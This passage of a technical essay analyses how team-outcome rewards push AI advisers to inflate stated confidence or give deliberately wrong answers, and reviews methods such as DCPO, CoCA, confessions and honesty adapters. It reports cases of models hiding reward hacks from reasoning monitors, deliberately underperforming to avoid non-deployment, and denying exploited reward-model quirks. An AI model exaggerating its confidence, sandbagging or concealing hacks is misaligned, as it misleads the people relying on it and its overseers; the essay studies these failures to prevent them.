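\text{exaggerated } (q=t):&\quad p - k\left[p(1-p) + (t-p)^2\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The AI gains by exaggerating whenever $p - h > k(t-p)^2$. In the opening case, with $h = 0.6$, $t = 0.8$ and $p = 0.7$, claiming 80% raises the pair's accuracy by 0.10 and worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, so the weight $k$ has to exceed 10 to deter exaggeration. At a weight of 1, the AI gains by exaggerating for every $p$ between about 0.63 and 0.80.

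The next table assumes that $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%.

| Weight on the Brier score | AI exaggerates when $p$ is | Share of reports exaggerated | ECE | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63–80% | 34% | 0.029 | 75.9% |
| 10 | 70–80% | 20% | 0.010 | 75.0% |
| 100 | 76–80% | 8% | 0.002 | 73.4% |
| Honest reports | never | 0% | 0 | 72.0% |

Even at a weight of 1, the penalty keeps the exaggerated reports at 80%, where the team reward alone would let them rise to 100%, and it keeps all the other reports honest. But no finite weight removes the exaggeration completely, because just below the threshold a tiny overstatement incurs almost no penalty and still gains nearly 0.20.

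An overall calibration score would probably not reveal the exaggeration. At a weight of 1, a third of the reports are exaggerated, yet the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.029, about the same as the 0.03 that counts as a success for RLCR on trivia. A developer would have to look at the distribution of reports and notice the cluster at exactly 80%.

The required weight varies with the partner. With the equally able partner who follows anything stated at 50% or more, reporting a true 55% as just under 50% gains 0.05 and costs about 0.0025, so the weight must be about 20. For a partner who responds gradually, following advice with a probability equal to the stated confidence, the best report is

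$$q = p + \frac{p-h}{2k}.$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $h = 0.6$, the reported confidence is 75% at a weight of 1 and 70.5% at a weight of 10. The exaggeration is smaller here, but it also never disappears completely.

### The team also makes wrong answers pay

These calculations hold the AI's answer fixed. If training can also change the answer, the hacking problem returns, even at a weight of 1. In the opening case, the AI could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The partner would ignore it and still be right 60% of the time, and the Brier score would be a perfect zero. At a weight of 1, the expected reward is 0.60 for the deliberately wrong answer, 0.48 for exaggerating and 0.39 for honesty.

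A heavier penalty makes this worse. At a weight of 10, which is needed to deter exaggeration at $p = 0.7$, a deliberately wrong answer earns the AI the most reward on any question where it is less than about 96% sure. The AI can earn reward without trying because its partner can still answer correctly alone.

A developer can close this loophole by also adding $k$ to the reward for each right answer the AI gives, which amounts to adding $k$ times the RLCR reward to the team reward. An honest attempt then earns $kp^2$ more than a deliberately wrong answer. The condition for exaggeration stays the same, so $k$ still has to exceed 10 to prevent it in the opening case. At that weight, the pair's result can change the reward by 1 point, while the AI's own answer and report can change it by 20. The pair's result then has little influence on the reward, which is a reason to train the report and the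 advice on separate signals instead.

### Tasks without an answer key

All of these methods depend on knowing which answers were right. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because errors by the automatic checker could make training unstable. Tan and colleagues warn that such errors may also bias the confidence a model learns to state.

Supervised training also requires labels marking each answer right or wrong. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier score to the probabilities a model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. It doesn't need the correct confidence for each question. This training cut a Llama model's average ECE over five sets of questions from 0.28 to 0.11.

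Nobody has such labels for much of the work people do with AI, such as planning a project or drafting a policy. In other cases, people find out whether the AI was right only much later, or only if they follow its advice. For example, a doctor who rejects a recommended treatment never learns whether it would have worked.

When human judgement is the label, the model's confidence becomes a forecast of approval rather than correctness. Suppose raters approve 90% of a model's answers of some kind, but only 70% are right. A proper scoring rule based on approval then gives the highest average score when the model reports 90% confidence, which overstates how often its answers are right. If a confident tone also makes raters more likely to approve, the model's report again affects the outcome used to score it.

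## Keeping the report's reward apart from the result

A heavier penalty for inaccuracy can outweigh the reward for exaggerating, but no penalty is heavy enough when the system's actual confidence is just below the partner's threshold. The alternative is to score the report only for its own accuracy and give it no credit for the pair's result. In the opening case, exaggeration still raises the pair's accuracy by ten percentage points, but the report earns nothing for that gain, so even a tiny reward for accurate reporting favours honesty.

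Ordinary training rewards the answer and the confidence report together. GRPO gives each response one number and applies it to every token. If the adviser writes an answer followed by "80%", and the human-AI pair turns out to be right, the update makes both the answer and the "80%" more likely.

### What the result can still reach

The AI's stated confidence must be scored against something the partner can't affect, which is whether the AI's own answer was correct, including when the partner rejects it. If it is scored against the pair's final decision or a user's approval, the AI's stated confidence can influence the outcome used to score it.

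The answer's reward also needs to be separate from the pair's result. Suppose the report is always honest, but the pair's result still trains the answer. The equally able partner follows any advice stated at 50% or more and is right 60% of the time when deciding alone. On a yes-or-no question, the adviser is 55% sure. If it gives its preferred answer and reports 55%, the partner follows it and the pair is right 55% of the time. If it gives the other answer and reports 45%, the partner decides alone and the pair is right 60% of the time. The team reward therefore teaches the adviser to give the answer it thinks is probably wrong, even though its reports are honest. Training the answer on its own correctness removes this incentive.

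The reward for any explanation should also be kept apart from the result. An adviser can report an accurate 70% and still write "clearly" in the sentence before it, so if the explanation is rewarded for the result, the adviser can learn to steer its teammate through the wording instead of the number.

### Separate credit within one response

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, by Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), describes a method that gives the answer and the confidence separate rewards and applies each reward only to the corresponding tokens. The researchers are concerned that a single combined reward puts accuracy and calibration in conflict. Their study does not involve a human partner.

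Their argument starts from the fact that a model usually has more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. An update that makes right answers more common therefore also raises average confidence, while an overconfident model needs to lower it. Let $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $\phi$ be the confidence that goes with each response, and let $\ell$ be a calibration loss that depends on average confidence $c$. The overlap between the update that improves accuracy and the one that improves calibration is then

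$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi),$$

which is negative whenever the model is overconfident and the covariance is positive.

The proof seems to support a weaker conclusion than the paper's, because it treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. Suppose a model is right half the time, with 90% confidence when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 80%, which is 30 points above its accuracy. If training raises its accuracy to 60% and changes nothing else, average confidence rises to 82% and the gap shrinks to 22 points. So raising accuracy does conflict with lowering confidence, but it doesn't by itself worsen calibration. Consistent with this, training on correctness alone in the paper's experiments lowered the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.372. However, a measure of overconfidence based on the probabilities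 of whole responses worsened, rising from 0.312 to 0.362.

The method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses to a problem. Each contains the reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. An automatic check gives each answer a 1 or a 0.
3. The target for each confidence lies halfway between the answer's own mark and the average mark of all eight.
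4. The confidence reward is minus the distance between the stated confidence and this target.
5. The training program compares each reward with its own average over the eight responses.
6. The correctness reward updates only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward updates only the confidence tokens.

The average in step 3 makes the training signal less noisy, since a single right answer is weak evidence of whether the model had a 60% or a 90% chance of being right. The individual mark rewards the model for distinguishing its good attempts from its bad ones.

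Step 4 has a flaw that is easy to fix. Suppose six of the eight answers are right, so the targets are 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right earns the most reward by stating 87.5% confidence, although only 75% of its answers are right. The reward uses the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule, but the paper's supporting theorem assumes one. Squaring the distance would make 75% the best report.

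The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on math problems. The table gives averages over five sets of competition problems, where the model stated its confidence each time.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness reward alone | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR (one combined reward) | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

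The last two rows give the fairest test of separating the two rewards, which added 3.5 points of accuracy and halved the calibration error. DCPO's gain over RLCR is nearly all in accuracy. RLCR was almost as well calibrated, so a combined reward doesn't always prevent good calibration. The model trained on correctness alone reached 60.4% accuracy when nobody asked for its confidence, so DCPO seems to add calibration without lowering accuracy.

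The pattern held for code and for two other models. On three sets of programming problems, DCPO matched the accuracy of training on correctness alone, at about 51%, and cut the average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved only 14% of the mathematics problems, still had an average ECE of about 0.31 after DCPO, compared with 0.55 after training on correctness alone. Separating the rewards can't give a model information it lacks about how likely its answers are to be correct.

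*Confidence Before Answering*, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), has the model state its confidence before it answers. Its method, CoCA, also rewards the answer and the confidence separately, but the confidence reward is the negative squared difference between the stated confidence and the success rate of the whole group of responses. The stated confidence is therefore a forecast of how often the model will get the question right. Training a model with 3 billion parameters only on mathematics cut its ECE from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions.

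An early forecast takes about ten tokens, so a person could take over a task before the AI has spent an hour on it. But it can't show whether this particular attempt went wrong, which a partner who already has the AI's answer often needs to know.

### Labels that go out of date

The training schedule can also make the two objectives interact again. Suppose a developer records which answers a model gets right, trains a confidence predictor on those labels, and then improves the model. The model may now get 70% of a certain kind of question right, up from 40%, but the predictor will still estimate 40%. Li and colleagues add that a predictor trained on labels that are never updated tends to learn surface signs of difficulty instead of the model's own uncertainty.

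Training for accuracy first and confidence afterwards has another problem. If the confidence reward can still change the answers, the model can earn it by refusing or answering evasively, as Damani and colleagues' model did when they trained it on the Brier score alone. CoCA avoids this by training answers and confidence together and applying each reward only to its own tokens. When Ma and colleagues calibrated their model on responses that its current version hadn't produced, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3% and the ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223.

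### Shared weights

Even with token masking, training on the answer tokens changes weights that also produce the report, so a model that learns to sound sure in its answers might come to state higher confidence as well.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows this kind of leak in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Developers often read this reasoning to find out what a model is doing. The researchers penalised only the final output, but the reasoning still became less revealing, for two reasons. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. And since each token depends on those before it, innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

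Each remedy addresses one of the routes. One uses separate models to write the reasoning and the output. The other removes the part of the training update that credits the reasoning for how the output looks, which is similar to what DCPO and CoCA do with their masks. In two of the three test settings, the remedies made the reasoning more revealing without hurting task performance.

Nobody seems to have measured this leak for confidence reports. It may well be smaller there than in a chain of thought, because a scored report has its own reward, which a chain of thought normally lacks. That reward counteracts drift, at least on the kinds of question that the training covers.

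### A penalty that reached the reasoning

The leak is worse when honesty directly lowers the model's reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. Meanwhile, signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

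If hacks became 26% more common, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The 61% therefore reflects how often the model used the vocabulary of hacking, and overstates how many hacks it stopped mentioning. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

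If a shortcut earns less reward when the model mentions it, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up either the shortcut or the mention, and the mention is easier to give up. The model would be under similar pressure to misreport its confidence if saying "I'm only 40% sure" lowered the reward for its answer.

Such mistakes are easy to make, so a developer who intends to keep two rewards apart still has to check that the code does so. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, affecting Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

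### Confessions

OpenAI has tried a design in which a model can't lose reward by being honest. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to add a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. The confession's reward depends only on its honesty, as judged by another model. A model that cheated on the task can therefore earn reward for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

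Barak and colleagues argue that a model can earn more reward by confessing honestly, even if it could fool the judge of its confessions as well as the judge of its answers. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more on average. Denying the trick in the confession may also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but an honest confession is easy, because the model only has to point to the trick. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more on average than denying it.

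An admission is also easier to check than a denial, because the judge has to verify only one fault, whereas confirming that an answer has no faults means looking for all of them. This makes honesty likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a judge that accepted 95% of false denials and 90% of true admissions would still teach the model to lie.

The researchers tested the argument with a judge they knew was bad at counting. They asked a model for texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter that alternates between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge got worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In the example that OpenAI published, the model confessed that it had labelled the sentences without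 meeting the counts.

In a later run, the researchers examined confessions on tests that were each designed to detect a particular kind of bad behaviour and were unlike those used in training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that it had broken an instruction, instead of just saying that it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved.

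One test gave the opposite result. The model had been told that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. In many of the confessions that the judge marked as failures, the model admitted the wrong answers but didn't say why it had given them. The missing reason could matter more to a human partner than the admission.

Confessions also fail more often when the model is honestly confused than when it deliberately broke an instruction. They can reveal misreporting, but not the error of an adviser that sincerely overrates itself. A model may also answer honestly about everything on the list without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues think that a chain of thought is more likely to reveal such problems, so they regard confessions and chain of thought as complementary.

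The argument that honesty is easier applies better to some reports than others. An agent that switched off error messages during a failed installation, as in the example by Lang and colleagues, can point to the command. An adviser that claimed 80% when its estimate was 70% has no such evidence, and one right or wrong answer wouldn't show whether it had misreported its confidence. A scoring rule applied over many answers is a better check on confidence. But the confession judge doesn't need the right answers, so developers can use confessions on tasks where those answers are unavailable and a scoring rule can't be applied.

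### A separate set of weights

A confession comes from the same weights as the answer, so training one could still affect the other. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) use an adapter, a small set of added weights that they can switch on and off, to produce the honest report. The main model answers with the adapter off. They then switch it on and ask for a review of the answer, ending with a pass or a fail. They delete the review before the conversation continues, so neither the user nor the main model sees it.

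This method trains an adapter on example reviews and uses no reward for the report. The researchers collected 28,321 reviews for six models, on 11 topics that include whether the model judged its confidence properly. Each adapter learned from only some of them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reviews. It had information on whether each response came from a neutral prompt or from one designed to cause bad behaviour, which might not be clear from the response alone.

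The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented quirks of a reward model, such as a preference for country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. Without the adapter, it never admitted to exploiting them. With the adapter, it flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a quirk and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model that read the same responses flagged 46.1%, so much of the adapter's success must come from knowledge inside the trained model.

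The adapter was much worse at detecting made-up statistics when its training didn't include them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may not register that it is inventing a number. Confessions have a similar problem when a model is honestly confused, and separating rewards or weights would not solve it.

Training a separate component to report confidence doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Ma and colleagues compared DCPO with a small independent network trained to predict from token probabilities whether an answer was right. The network couldn't affect the answers, but its average ECE was 0.271, about twice DCPO's. An adapter keeps the report's training from changing the main model, but later training can still change it. If the developer trains the main model on team results, the internal states that the adapter reads will change, and its reviews may become less accurate until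 it is retrained too.

### Correcting the report or correcting the reader

Suppose the separation works and the adviser in the opening case reports 70%. Its partner still ignores anything below 80%, so the pair is right 60% of the time instead of 70%. Honest reporting means losing gains like those Vodrahalli and colleagues obtained with inflated confidence. To recover them without false reports, a developer has to change how the person interprets the reported confidence or what else the person sees.

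The partner may insist on 80% confidence because they overrate their own judgement. The developer could change the display to correct this by showing two true figures: the adviser gets seven in ten such questions right, and the partner gets six. This requires a record of the partner's unaided decisions, which many workplaces don't keep. Developers also must not let a program choose the display's colours, scales and phrases by the pair's results, because it can find a format that makes 70% look like 80%, which would mislead the partner as a false report does. They can guard against this by asking readers what chance the display conveys and keeping only formats that readers take to mean about 70%.

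Training the person takes longer. People can learn to interpret a miscalibrated AI's confidence, as they did in *Learning to Trust*, but they need quick feedback. A warning alone may just make them follow good advice too rarely. Someone who makes two difficult decisions a week and learns the outcome months later may never get enough practice.

Separate rewards make such practice more worthwhile, though. If the team reward trains the reports, the meaning of 80% can shift with every update, and the person has to learn it again. What the person learned from one version still applies to the next if each is trained to be right 80% of the time when it reports 80%, at least on the kinds of question where the calibration holds.

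The adviser can also try to influence the decision openly, for example by saying "I'm 70% sure, and I recommend using my answer, because people working alone get about 60% of these right." A separate reward trains the stated confidence to be accurate, and the team reward trains only the recommendation, which the partner knows is meant to persuade.

The threshold model suggests that this division could work. Suppose the partner follows a recommendation with some fixed probability $r$ and otherwise decides alone. Recommending the answer then changes the pair's chance of being right by

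$$r\,(p-h),$$

which is positive exactly when the adviser is more likely to be right than the partner. A low $r$ makes the gain smaller but doesn't change when to recommend, so even a stubborn partner gives the adviser no reason to recommend answers that are worse than their own. This depends on the recommendation being a plain yes or no. If the adviser could also write "I strongly recommend", and partners followed that more often, the team reward would favour the strong version every time $p$ exceeded $h$, however slightly.

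Open advice improves the result less than an inflated report does, because the partner can refuse it. With $r$ at one half, the pair in the opening case is right 65% of the time, halfway between the rates for the honest report alone and the inflated one. Open advice may also weaken the partner's role as a check. A doctor who simply follows recommendations stops contributing what only the doctor knows about the patient, and the adviser's estimate of $h$ is an average that may be wrong for that patient.

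Adjusting the reported confidence to suit the partner is quicker than any of these, and it might produce the best result in an emergency with a single decision and a well-understood partner. But other people usually see the number too. A colleague may take over the case, or an investigator may read the record after something has gone wrong, and an 80% chosen to move one hesitant person would mislead either of them. With an accurate 70%, the partner can also make decisions that the team reward didn't cover, such as whether to pay for another test.
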